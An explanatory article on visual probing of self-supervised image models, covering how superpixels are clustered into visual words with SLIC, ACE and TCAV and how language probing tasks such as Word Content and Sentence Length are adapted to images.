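# Probing image classifiers with superpixel visual words

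## What probing is and why images need words

Probing is a way to find out what information a trained neural network stores about its inputs. Researchers train a small classifier on only the numbers that the network computes for each input, then measure how well it predicts a chosen property. The method developed in natural language processing, where the inputs are words and sentences. A group centred on Warsaw University of Technology and the Jagiellonian University in Kraków applied it to photographs. In *Explaining Self-Supervised Image Representations with Visual Probing*, Basaj, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) cut each image into patches, matched the patches to a small dictionary of "visual words", and ran adapted language tests on image models.

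### Representations, probes and scores

An image network takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and computes a much shorter list from it, layer by layer. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, takes in 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers, and condenses them into 2,048 just before the classification step. Those 2,048 numbers are the image's representation, and a person can't tell by looking at them whether the picture shows a street.

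A representation is frozen when the network's weights stay fixed while researchers train probes on it. The network gives the same 2,048 numbers for a photograph of a street before and after they train a hundred probes. Freezing keeps this training from adding knowledge to the network.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's representations. In the work on images, it is logistic regression, which computes a probability p = σ(w·x + b). Here x is the representation of an image, w holds one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in x, b is a constant, and σ maps its input to between 0 and 1. To probe for streets, a researcher labels a set of images "street" or "no street", fits w and b on most of them, and scores the probe on the rest. If the probe does well, the representation holds information about streets in a form that a weighted sum can pick up, even though no one trained the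 network to detect streets.

A powerful probe might work out the property for itself from traces in its input, and its success would then reveal little about the network. *Visual Probing* (Oleszkiewicz, Basaj and colleagues, 2021), the extended version of the first paper, gives this as the reason most researchers keep probes simple, and notes that the question is still under debate. But a simple probe can miss a property that the network stores in a tangled form no weighted sum can recover. A low score from a logistic regression therefore shows only that the property is not linearly readable, and the network may still encode it.

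Image researchers had for years used something very like a probe, called linear evaluation. They freeze a network and train one linear layer on its representations to sort images into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.28 million labelled photographs. They then report the share of validation images for which the layer's top choice is right. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, reached 74.3% this way with a ResNet-50 trained without labels. The same test on a network with random weights gave 1.4%, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. The Warsaw and Kraków papers call this ImageNet test the target task and measure the other probes against it.

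Probes for visual words need a score other than accuracy, because a word may be rare. If a visual word occurs in 5 images out of 100, a classifier that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. The AUC (area under the curve) avoids this problem by measuring the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three street photographs get scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two photographs without streets get 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a street photograph with one without streets, and the street photograph scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A classifier that gives every image the same score has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

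### The tests that came from language

Most of the language tasks that the image researchers borrowed come from *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018), which examined what one vector can hold about a whole sentence. Researchers usually judged such vectors by using them for a practical task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A good result on such a task doesn't show how the system achieved it. Conneau and colleagues point out that on one data set for this task, checking for negation words already gives good accuracy.

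A probing task tests whether a network's vectors encode one simple property. For example, to test for tense in a trained translation network, researchers freeze the network, compute vectors for many sentences, and train a classifier to predict the tense of each sentence's main verb from its vector. If the classifier succeeds, the network is storing tense in a form the classifier can read. The procedure needs only vectors from the network, so it works on any architecture and allows comparisons between very different ones.

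They built ten such tasks from a corpus of books, each with 100,000 training sentences and equal numbers of examples in every class. The work on images later used three of them.

Sentence length is the simplest probing task. The sentences run from 5 to 28 words, and the probe must predict which of six equal-width bins each one falls into.

For word content, the researchers picked 1,000 mid-frequency words, those ranked between 2,000 and 3,000 in the corpus, and collected sentences that contain exactly one of them. The probe has to identify which one. Because each sentence contains only one of the words, the task is ordinary classification with a single right answer, and the probe doesn't need a separate vector for the word in question.

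Semantic odd man out is harder. The researchers replaced a random noun or verb with another, and the probe must tell altered sentences from intact ones. In one example the speaker "wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the book had "ploy". They chose replacements that form word pairs with their neighbours about as common as the original pairs, so that an unusual pair would not reveal the swap. This precaution worked, since a baseline classifier that used only words and word pairs did worse than guessing. Some swaps produce perfectly good sentences, such as one where "onion" replaces "cork", which limits how accurate any classifier can be. Human judges, voting by majority, got 81.2% right.

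In the fourth borrowed task, Character Bin, the probe predicts how many characters a single word has, grouped into bins. The task comes from *LINSPECTOR* (Şahin, Vania and colleagues, 2019), a set of 15 tasks for word vectors in 24 languages. Word length was meant as a rough proxy for grammatical complexity. In Turkish, where speakers stack endings onto a stem, one long word such as *katılamayanlardan* can express an English clause ("he/she is one of the folks who can not participate"). The image papers cite the task through its companion web tool, described in *LINSPECTOR WEB* (Eichler, Şahin and Gurevych, 2019), which lists word length among the surface properties.

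### Text repeats and pictures do not

All four tasks depend on ready-made words that recur. "Street" is spelled the same way in every sentence, so it is easy to label a million sentences by whether they contain it. Photographs have no such units. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, suggested that this difference may explain why learning without labels succeeded in language before it did in vision. They pointed out that text is made of discrete units, whereas the raw signal of an image is continuous, high-dimensional and "not structured for human communication". Gidaris, Bursuc and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Representations by Predicting Bags of Visual Words*, added that words carry more meaning than pixels, and that small changes to pixel values can leave a picture's content unchanged.

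The natural substitute for a word is a superpixel, a connected patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. An algorithm can cut any photograph into a few dozen superpixels, which tend to follow visible boundaries, so one might cover a stretch of road and another part of a car door. But unlike words, superpixels don't recur, because no two photographs share an identical patch of road. A label such as "contains this superpixel" would be true of only one image, which is too few positive examples to train a classifier.

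Computer vision researchers already had a way to get words from images, by grouping similar patches and treating each group as one word. Around 2000, researchers trying to recognise materials such as concrete, rug, marble and leather from photographs clustered tiny pieces of surface into a vocabulary of about 100 prototypes. They called these prototypes textons, and examples include ridges, grooves, spots and stripes. Basaj and colleagues trace the original definition of a visual word to that work.

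Sivic and Zisserman (2003), in *Video Google*, took the comparison with text further. They wanted to find every appearance of an object in a feature film as quickly as a search engine finds web pages. They detected distinctive regions in each frame and described each region by 128 numbers. They then grouped these descriptions with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters and assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. Each cluster served as a visual word. They used about 6,000 clusters for one type of region and 10,000 for another, because retrieval worked best with those numbers. They could then represent a frame as a list of word counts and apply the tools of text search directly. They also used a stop list, as search engines do for "the" and "an", and dropped the most frequent 5% of visual words and the rarest 10%. On their test frames from *Run Lola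 Run*, matching by visual words performed no worse than comparing the descriptions of regions directly.

By 2020 researchers were also using visual words to train networks. Gidaris and colleagues clustered one network's internal features into visual words, then taught a second network to predict which of them an image contains from a cropped and recoloured copy. The Warsaw and Kraków group used visual words only to label probing tasks, and defined them without using the models under study. A separate network trained on labelled images, the labelling network, embeds the superpixels to determine which word each one belongs to. The group considered this independence essential for a fair comparison, since a dictionary made from one model's own features could favour that model.

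In the resulting mapping, an image corresponds to a sentence, a cluster of similar superpixels to a word, and the pixels inside a superpixel to the characters of a word. Basaj and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "A dark-colored car moves along a narrow street" and a street photograph. A probe can test whether the sentence is long, whether it concerns a street, and whether one of its words does not fit. Close equivalents for the photograph are whether it is complex, whether it contains a street, and whether someone has altered it.

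The analogy holds better at some levels than at others. "Street" always has six letters, but two superpixels that belong to the same visual word can differ greatly in their number of pixels, so "word length" in images is a property of the individual patch, not the word. Words in a sentence also come in a fixed order, while patches are arranged in two dimensions with no first or last. The most important difference is in meaning. Speakers of a language agree on what "street" refers to, but a visual word is a group of superpixels formed by a clustering algorithm, and someone has to look at the group afterwards and decide what, if anything, its members have in common. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge this in the extended paper, and for this reason they asked volunteers to describe the words.

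### Three papers and four models

The work appeared in three stages. The 2021 conference paper presented the mapping and image versions of the four language tasks, with a dictionary of 100 visual words from 55 ImageNet classes.

The extended version, last revised in August 2022, replaced that dictionary with 50 words shared across all 1,000 classes. Forty volunteers used terms from the vision scientist David Marr's theory of perception to rate how far brightness, colour, texture, lines, shape or three-dimensional form accounted for a given word. The group also redesigned the odd-man-out and character tasks and added a fifth task, Mutual Word Content, which concerns words that two images have in common and has no counterpart in language.

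Neither paper could show whether a network relies on the information a probe detects. *Which Visual Features Impact the Performance of Target Task in Self-supervised Learning?* (Oleszkiewicz, Basaj and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with amnesic probing, which deletes a visual word from the representation and measures how much ImageNet accuracy falls.

All three papers examine the same four models. Each is self-supervised, which means that it learned from images without human labels by solving a puzzle made from the images themselves. The usual puzzle starts with two altered copies, or views, of one photograph, for instance two different crops with shifted colours. A contrastive method trains the network to give the two views similar representations and to give views of different photographs dissimilar ones. The four models vary this recipe:

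- **MoCo v1**, from He and colleagues, compares each view with a long queue of stored representations of other images, which a slowly updated copy of the network has computed.
- **SimCLR v2**, from *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners* (2020), is contrastive too, and compares the views only after passing them through extra layers, the projection head, an idea it shares with its predecessor SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced.
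- **BYOL**, from Grill and colleagues, drops the dissimilar pairs and trains one network to predict the output of a second, whose weights are a slow-moving average of its own.
- **SwAV**, from Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*, sorts views into clusters and predicts the cluster code of one view from the representation of the other.

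The group used public ResNet-50 versions of all four methods, so every representation has 2,048 numbers. Differences between the models therefore come from how they were trained rather than from vector size. The methods appeared between November 2019 and June 2020, and the findings describe that generation of image models.

Under linear evaluation in the 2021 paper, MoCo v1 classifies 60.6% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, SimCLR v2 and BYOL about 72% each, and SwAV 75.3%. These figures do not show what one representation contains that another lacks. The explanation methods then in common use offered little help, because most dealt with networks trained on labels, and many highlighted individual pixels, which Basaj and colleagues found hard to connect with any recognisable concept.

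## Building the visual vocabulary

The Warsaw and Kraków group built its dictionary of visual words with ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), an algorithm that Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). ACE takes a trained classifier and a few dozen photographs from one class, such as police vans. It cuts the photographs into patches, groups the patches that the classifier represents in similar ways, and ranks the groups by their effect on the classifier's score for "police van". Ghorbani and colleagues wanted to explain classifiers, whereas the Warsaw and Kraków group wanted to use the groups of patches as words. Basaj and colleagues objected to textons, another source of recurring patches, because the texton method ignores whether a patch matters to any model's predictions.

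### Cutting photographs into superpixels

The method starts with SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), the superpixel algorithm that Achanta, Shaji and colleagues presented in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (2011). SLIC is k-means applied to the pixels of a single image. It represents each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position, so nearby pixels with similar colours tend to share a cluster.

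The user chooses the number of superpixels, k, for an image of N pixels. SLIC places k cluster centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k), which is about 32 pixels for a 224 by 224 image and 50 superpixels. SLIC then moves each centre to the spot in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood where the colour changes least, so that no centre starts on an edge or a noisy pixel. Next, it assigns each pixel to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its pixels. Ten rounds of these two steps are enough for most images. Finally, SLIC reassigns pixels cut off from the rest of their cluster to a neighbouring superpixel, so that every superpixel is connected.

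"Nearest" needs a definition, because colour and position have different units. Achanta and colleagues combine them as

D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² · m²)

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels, and m sets how much position counts. Dividing by S matters because without it position would dominate in large superpixels and colour in small ones.

Suppose S is 32 and m is 10, the default. A pixel lies 16 pixels from a centre on a car door, with a colour difference of 10, and 30 pixels from a centre on the road, with a colour difference of 3. Its combined distance is 11.2 to the door centre and 9.8 to the road centre, so it joins the road superpixel. With m at 40, the distances become 22.4 and 37.6, and the pixel joins the door superpixel because the door centre is closer in the image. Raising m makes superpixels more compact and less ragged, but also more likely to cut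 across visible boundaries.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried several superpixel methods and chose SLIC for its speed and performance. Achanta and colleagues had compared SLIC with five other methods on 300 photographs with hand-drawn outlines. SLIC's boundaries matched 82% of the hand-drawn edges, against 84% for the best method. SLIC took 0.36 seconds to segment a 320 by 240 image, while normalised cuts, an older method, took 178. At those speeds, segmenting ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at three superpixel sizes would take about 16 days with SLIC and nearly 22 years with normalised cuts on the same computer. The accuracy figures are for images cut into about 500 superpixels, though, so they may not hold for ACE, which uses far fewer.

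ACE runs SLIC three times on each photograph, with targets of 15, 50 and 80 superpixels. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the patches are roughly 58, 32 and 25 pixels across. Ghorbani and colleagues used three sizes to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures, since a patch big enough to hold a wheel is too big to isolate the rubber. Each image yields about 145 superpixels, and every pixel belongs to three of them, so the patches overlap, unlike words in a sentence.

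Ghorbani and colleagues chose SLIC over a neural network trained to label every pixel with an object class, because such networks need more computation and most can't segment at several resolutions. They accepted that SLIC, which groups pixels only by colour and position, produces some patches that mean nothing and others that contain several things at once. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) reports that the choice of segmentation algorithm strongly influences the explanations produced by LIME, a method that explains a classifier's decision by switching an image's superpixels on and off.

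### Turning superpixels into vectors

To compare superpixels by more than average colour, the method passes each one through a trained network. The network takes a rectangular image of fixed size, but a superpixel has an irregular outline, so Ghorbani and colleagues fill the area around it with grey and stretch the result to the input size without preserving its proportions. A strip 90 pixels wide and 30 tall becomes a 224 by 224 square, enlarged about 2.5 times in width and 7.5 times in height. The grey value is 117.5, which their classifier, Inception-V3, converts to zero before its first layer.

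Stretching lets one visual word cover objects of different sizes. ACE, for example, put two car windows into the same group although one was twice as large as the other. However, the network receives distorted shapes with no information about their original size. Ghorbani and colleagues found that stretching worked well enough in practice, but noted that it works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and proportion.

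The labelling network in all three Warsaw and Kraków papers is GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2014. The group takes its vectors from the layer mixed4c, the fifth of the network's nine main blocks. The layer's depth affects which patches count as similar, because early layers group patches by colour and texture and late layers group them by object. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception-V3 and chose mixed_8 as the best compromise.

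Basaj and colleagues say they used ACE's original settings, but this is only partly true because they used a different network and layer from the ACE paper. Their choice does match the example run in the public *ACE* code (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019), which uses GoogLeNet and mixed4c.

Vectors from a self-supervised network would have kept ImageNet's labels from shaping the dictionary, but the group wanted a dictionary independent of the four models under study.

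### Grouping superpixels into concepts

ACE clusters the superpixels of each class separately. Ghorbani and colleagues used 50 photographs per class, which gives about 7,250 superpixels, and grouped the superpixels' vectors into 25 clusters with k-means. They relied on an earlier finding that distances between vectors in the late layers of ImageNet networks match human judgements of similarity fairly well. They also tried two clustering algorithms that don't need the number of clusters in advance, but k-means with 25 clusters worked best. One of the two, affinity propagation, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters and needed a second round of clustering.

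K-means assigns every superpixel to a cluster, even those that resemble no others. To remove these outliers, ACE keeps only the 40 superpixels closest to the centre of each cluster, which leaves at most 1,000 of the 7,250.

It also drops whole clusters that are too rare in the class. The fear here is of a single photograph with a large lawn, which can fill a cluster with near-identical patches of grass even though grass has nothing to do with police vans. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van and forms a cluster that belongs there. With 50 photographs, a cluster stays if it meets any one of these conditions:

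- its superpixels come from more than 25 photographs;
- they come from more than 12 photographs, and the cluster has more than 50 superpixels;
- the cluster has more than 100 superpixels.

Anyone who reimplements the rules should count cluster sizes before trimming. Ghorbani and colleagues describe trimming first, but it leaves at most 40 superpixels in each cluster, so applying the limits of 50 and 100 afterward would exclude every cluster.

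The remaining clusters are the concepts of the class. In the extended version of the visual probing work, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues kept about 18 of the 25 clusters per class, or about 18,000 concepts across ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Scoring concepts with TCAV

Eighteen thousand concepts are too many for a dictionary, so the group ranked them by TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) score. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced this score, which estimates how often a concept, such as stripes, pushes a classifier towards a class, such as zebra.

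The method first finds a direction for the concept inside the network. Kim and colleagues collect examples of stripes and some random images, record the network's activations for both at one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. This classifier is a probe like those in the previous section. The concept activation vector, v, is its weight vector scaled to length 1, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets.

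They then ask what happens to the zebra score when the values for a zebra photograph move a tiny step along v. Let f(x) be the layer's values for photograph x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those values into the zebra score. The rate of change is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h gives the rate at which the zebra score changes with each of the layer's values. The dot product multiplies each rate by the matching component of v and adds the results. Take a layer with only two values and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a small step towards stripes raises the score. If the gradient for another is (0.5, −1), then S = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, and the same step lowers it.

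The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (number of photographs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of photographs in the class)

If the step raises the zebra score in 45 of 50 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. ACE uses the superpixels in a cluster as the concept's examples, so nobody has to collect photographs of stripes.

Any set of images, even a random one, yields some direction v. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random images each time, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. The example run in the public ACE code uses 40 repetitions.

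TCAV has two drawbacks as a filter for a dictionary. It counts only the sign of S(x), so a concept that slightly raises the class score in every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1, while one that raises it strongly in half of them gets 0.5. Dropping the concepts with the lowest TCAV scores also removes those that reliably lower the class score, although a TCAV score of 0.1 is as far from chance as 0.9.

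The largest drawback is that the score reflects what the labelling network uses to classify, which can differ from what a photograph contains. In ACE's results for police vans, asphalt scored as unimportant, however often it appeared. Asphalt would be useful in a dictionary for asking whether a photograph shows a street, but the filter keeps it only if it matters for some other class. Sivic and Zisserman pruned their visual words by frequency, which needs no classifier and would keep common surroundings unless they were common enough to fall on the stop list.

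### From concepts to words

In their 2021 paper, Basaj and colleagues worked with 55 ImageNet classes of animals, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and fruits. Each class produced more than a dozen concepts. They kept the 100 concepts with the highest TCAV scores as visual words, while making sure that every class had at least one.

This procedure doesn't remove the duplicates that arise because ACE runs on each class separately. If grass scores well for two animals, it can enter the dictionary twice, and a patch of lawn is then assigned to one word or the other based on tiny differences in its vector. Guaranteeing places to each class also uses up to 55 of the dictionary's 100 places, even if a class has no concept worth including.

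The extended version covers all 1,000 classes and adds a step to group similar concepts. Oleszkiewicz and colleagues dropped the 12,000 concepts with the lowest TCAV scores and used k-means to group the remaining 6,000 into 50 clusters. Each cluster is a visual word and contains 120 concepts on average. In the amnesic probing paper, they explain that concepts from different ImageNet classes are too similar for each to be its own word, and that they wanted words shared between classes. The procedure does not require exactly 50 clusters.

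| | 2021 version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 55 | 1,000 |
| Concepts per class | more than 12 | about 18 |
| Concepts kept by TCAV score | 100, at least one per class | 6,000 |
| Merging across classes | none | k-means into 50 clusters |
| Visual words | 100 | 50 |
| How a new superpixel gets its word | nearest word | nearest concept, then that concept's word |

A word merged from 120 concepts is broader than a concept from a single class, and k-means assigns every concept to one of the 50 clusters whether or not it fits. As a result, some words may be mixtures with no common theme, though others are easy to name, such as one made of grass.

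### Matching new superpixels to words

Once the dictionary exists, the group can label any photograph. SLIC cuts it into superpixels at the three sizes, and GoogLeNet turns each padded superpixel into a mixed4c vector. In the 2021 version, each superpixel gets the nearest of the 100 words.

The extended version finds the concept nearest to a superpixel, out of 6,000, and gives the superpixel the word that concept belongs to. The result can differ from choosing the word with the nearest centre, because the centre of a broad word may be far from many of its own concepts. Suppose each vector is a single number. Word A contains concepts at 0, 1 and 8, with its centre at 3, and word B contains concepts at 14 and 15, with its centre at 14.5. A new superpixel at 9 is closer to B's centre (5.5 away) than to A's (6 away), but its nearest concept is the one at 8, so the extended version assigns it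 word A. That is more sensible, since the superpixel nearly coincides with one of A's concepts.

Both rules give every superpixel a word, even if it is far from every word in the vocabulary. ACE discards outliers when it builds the concepts, but the labelling step does not. A patch that belongs to one of the 12,000 discarded concepts still gets the word of the closest surviving concept. Some of the labels that the probes must predict are therefore wrong, and even a good representation can't correct them. Leaving superpixels unlabelled beyond a cut-off distance would remove some of these errors, but someone would have to choose the distance.

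### How well ACE's concepts hold up

Ghorbani and colleagues tested ACE on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with Inception-V3 as the classifier. To check whether the superpixels in a concept belong together, they first showed 30 people sets of six images, five from one concept and one intruder, and asked them to find the intruder. People were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that humans had labelled by hand. Each figure is based on 15 questions, and both are so close to 100% that the test was too easy to separate good concepts from very good ones.

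A second test measured whether people find the concepts meaningful. Thirty participants compared four superpixels from one concept with four random superpixels from the same class, and chose the concept as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described it in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, and 77% gave one of the two most common words. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so they recognised the same thing but chose words that cover different amounts of it.

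The third test measured how important the concepts were to the classifier. Using 1,000 validation images, Ghorbani and colleagues removed concepts from each image, starting with the highest TCAV score. After five removals, the classifier misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The top five concepts alone recovered about 80% of the original accuracy. The researchers also pasted superpixels from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the classifier still named the right class more than 80% of the time.

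*Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) argues that deletion tests like these, borrowed from earlier explanation methods, have serious unresolved limitations, and that each new concept method tends to introduce its own measure. One problem with ACE's test is that an image with five holes is unlike anything in the training set, so a classifier may fail on it for reasons that have little to do with the missing concepts.

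For the visual vocabulary, the evidence from human participants matters more than the evidence on importance, but it applies only in part. The participants judged single-class concepts from a different network and layer, and none of them judged a word that merges 120 concepts from many classes.

Ghorbani and colleagues also report that errors in segmentation, clustering or the similarity measure sometimes produce meaningless or incoherent concepts. These were rare and never among the five most important concepts of any class. The TCAV filter may therefore remove some of them, which is a better reason to use it than importance itself.

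The filter doesn't catch near-duplicates. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network treats the three as different or whether one "ocean" concept would be enough. In the 2021 recipe, these concepts could take three of the 100 places. The extended recipe might merge them, since its second round of k-means groups concepts with similar vectors.

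The grey padding is harder to fix because it affects every superpixel. GoogLeNet learned from whole photographs, not stretched patches on a grey background. Its vectors for these patches may reflect their outline or the amount of grey around them as well as their contents. If so, two superpixels can be assigned to the same visual word because their outlines are similar.

### Better segments and other ways to feed them in

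*Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, a method meant to fix both the segmentation and the padding. It replaces SLIC with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a large network that outlines objects and their parts in photographs. Because SAM learned from outlines that people had annotated, its segments tend to match things people would name. Grobrügge and colleagues ran SAM on 400 photographs per class and kept every segment that covered at least 1% of the image.

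HU-MCD also drops the grey filler, on the grounds that few filler colours are truly neutral to a network and that padding and resizing distort its output. It instead uses layer masking, a technique from earlier work on convolutional networks. The full image goes into the network together with a mask that marks the segment. After each layer, the method keeps only the values that depend on pixels inside the segment. This is close to running the network on an irregularly shaped image, and the segment keeps its size and proportions.

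A convolution near a segment's boundary needs pixels from both sides of it. The original technique fills in the missing pixels with averages of their neighbours inside the segment. With outlines as tight as SAM's, this can smear away the shape, so that a car tyre becomes a uniform blob. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore start masking only after the first layer, whose 7 by 7 windows take in a narrow band of surroundings. They also shrink the mask slightly for segments that cover more than a quarter of the image, because a large piece of background would otherwise reveal the outline of the object cut out of it.

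Grobrügge and colleagues set the number of clusters according to how many segments SAM finds in an average photograph of the class, whereas ACE always uses 25. They keep only clusters with more than 50 segments. Unlike the visual vocabulary, HU-MCD can also leave out patches that fit no concept. It represents each concept as a set of directions in the network's feature space and omits segments whose vectors lie mainly in the part of the space that no concept covers.

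Grobrügge and colleagues compared methods by showing 41 people a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five groups of example segments from the same class, and asking which group the region belonged to. People chose correctly 70.24% of the time with HU-MCD's concepts and 42.93% of the time with ACE's. With MCD, a third method that doesn't use segments, they were correct 31.22% of the time. Random guessing would give 20%. Participants found 67.12% of HU-MCD's concepts recognisable, against 45.66% of ACE's.

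ACE's 42.93% in the newer study is far below the 99% from its own intruder test, but the tasks differ. In the newer study, all five candidate groups come from the same class, and the participant has to match a new region from a new photograph to one of them. That is closer to what the visual vocabulary requires, which is assigning superpixels from unseen photographs to words. The result suggests that many ACE concepts are hard to tell apart from others in the same class.

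The comparison covers only ten quite distinct classes. HU-MCD also changes the segmentation, masking, clustering and importance scores at once, so the comparison can't separate SAM's contribution from the effect of removing the grey. HU-MCD also beat ACE on deletion and insertion tests, but these are open to the criticism of such tests above.

A rebuilt visual vocabulary could use the two main changes, layer masking and SAM, separately. Layer masking looks easier to adopt, since GoogLeNet is also a convolutional network and the rest of the method could stay the same. SLIC's smallest patches isolate stretches of grass or sky, and several visual words contain little else. SAM outlines objects and parts, so it would probably supply more wheels and windows and fewer patches of plain texture. It became available only in 2023, after all three papers.

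A simpler option is to cut photographs into squares instead of irregular shapes, since squares need no filler. Grobrügge and colleagues describe an earlier concept method, CRAFT, that uses square crops for this reason, though it still has to resize them.

*Is an Image Also Worth 16x16=256 Superpixels?* (Avelar, Tavares and Lamb, 2026) compares small transformer classifiers trained on images divided either into SLIC superpixels or into a regular grid. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, the two were nearly tied, with 67.7% accuracy for SLIC and 67.3% for the grid. On CIFAR10, whose images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, the grid was clearly better, with a best validation accuracy of 75.5% against 67.0% for SLIC.

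Avelar and colleagues also ran into problems with the widely used scikit-image implementation of SLIC. It sometimes returned more or fewer superpixels than requested, and some superpixels were wider than twice the grid spacing S.

The tie weakens the assumption that patches must follow visible boundaries to be useful. It doesn't prove that squares would give an equally good vocabulary, because their classifiers learned from the patches directly, without clustering them into words. The word-length task would also be impossible with squares, since every patch on a regular grid has the same number of pixels.

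## Setting the probing tasks and training the probes

Once every superpixel has a visual word, the group can treat a photograph as a collection of words and adapt language tasks to images. Each task needs an input for the probe, a rule for labeling it, and a score.

As a toy example, suppose SLIC cuts a photograph into six superpixels and the vocabulary has four words, W0 to W3. The labelling network assigns the superpixels to W1, W1, W0, W3, W1 and W0.

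### Word Content

Word Content tests whether a probe can use the representation of a whole photograph to predict which visual words the photograph contains. In their amnesic probing paper, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues write the label of photograph i as a vector z_i ∈ {0, 1}^N, where N is the number of words. Entry z_i[j] is 1 if at least one superpixel in the photograph belongs to word j, and 0 otherwise.

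The toy photograph has the label (1, 1, 0, 1), because only W2 is missing. W1 covers three superpixels and W3 only one, but both get a 1. The group trains a separate probe for each word, 100 in the 2021 version and 50 in the extended one, and reports their average AUC.

In the language version, every sentence contained exactly one of 1,000 target words, and the probe had to identify it. A photograph may contain dozens of visual words, so the image task became a set of independent yes/no questions. Conneau and colleagues classed the language task as a test of surface information, because anyone can solve it by looking for the word in the sentence. Basaj and colleagues argue that the image task requires semantic knowledge, since a probe has to recognise what a patch represents. This is less true of some visual words, such as grass, which a probe can recognise from little more than its green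 colour and fine texture.

The "at least one superpixel" rule also makes the labels sensitive to matching errors. A photograph has about 145 superpixels across the three sizes, and each is assigned a word even if none fits well. If each superpixel had an independent 1% chance of being assigned to the grass word by mistake, a photograph without any grass would have a 1 − 0.99^145, or about 77%, chance of being labeled "yes" for grass. At a 0.1% error rate, the chance would be about 13%. Real errors cluster in similar patches, so these figures overstate the problem, but requiring two or three matching superpixels would be an easy way to test how much these errors matter.

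### Sentence Length

The literal image equivalent of sentence length would be the number of superpixels. That number carries almost no information, because the user sets it in advance and SLIC cuts a blank wall and a crowded market into about as many pieces. The group therefore counts the distinct visual words in the photograph:

L_i = z_i[1] + z_i[2] + … + z_i[N]

The toy photograph has six superpixels but a length of 3. Similarly, the sentence "the dog saw the cat" would have a length of 4, because "the" is counted only once. The input is again the representation of the whole photograph, and the probe predicts which range, or bin, the length falls into.

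The 2021 version uses five bins of equal width. Basaj and colleagues illustrate simple images with photographs of fewer than 13 distinct words and complex ones with photographs of more than 42. Those limits fit bins ten words wide, with three bins covering 13 to 42. The language task used six bins for sentences of 5 to 28 words, so each bin was four words wide.

Basaj and colleagues treat a photograph's length, meaning its number of distinct visual words, as a stand-in for semantic complexity. Unlike the length of a sentence in words, this number depends on the vocabulary as well as the photograph. Merging W0 and W1 in the toy example would reduce the photograph's length from 3 to 2 without changing the image. The extended version has only 50 words in its vocabulary, so no photograph can be longer than 50, and a length of 43 means something different there than it did in 2021.

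The three segmentation sizes also affect the count. A car may contribute one word as a large patch, another as a door and a third as a piece of paint, so a photograph's length depends partly on how much the labelling network's words for the same object vary with scale.

### Character Bin

In Character Bin, unlike the two tasks above, the network under study receives a single superpixel on a grey background, and the probe uses the representation of that patch. In the language version, the task was to predict how many characters a word has. For images, Basaj and colleagues counted the pixels that aren't grey and sorted the counts into six bins.

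Superpixel size depends heavily on how many pieces SLIC aims for. In a 224 by 224 photograph, the average superpixel has about 3,350 pixels when SLIC aims for 15 pieces, 1,000 when it aims for 50 and 630 when it aims for 80. The size label also depends on whether the pixels are counted before or after ACE stretches each patch to fill the network's input. After stretching, a rectangle of 10 by 10 pixels and one of 90 by 90 both fill all 50,176 positions and get the same label. Before stretching, their counts differ by a factor of 81, but the stretched input gives the network little direct evidence of the original size apart from blur. Anyone who reruns the task has to choose when to count and should keep that choice the same for every model.

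*Reading Between the Layers* (2026) uses a similar task to probe vision transformers, a type of network described below, on pictures of printed words. One probe sorts the words into four length bins, from 3–5 to 12–14 letters, with 300 words per bin, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The paper warns that the width of the picture alone reveals the word's length, so a probe can succeed without any information about letters. The same problem arises with superpixels if the amount of grey around a patch reveals its size.

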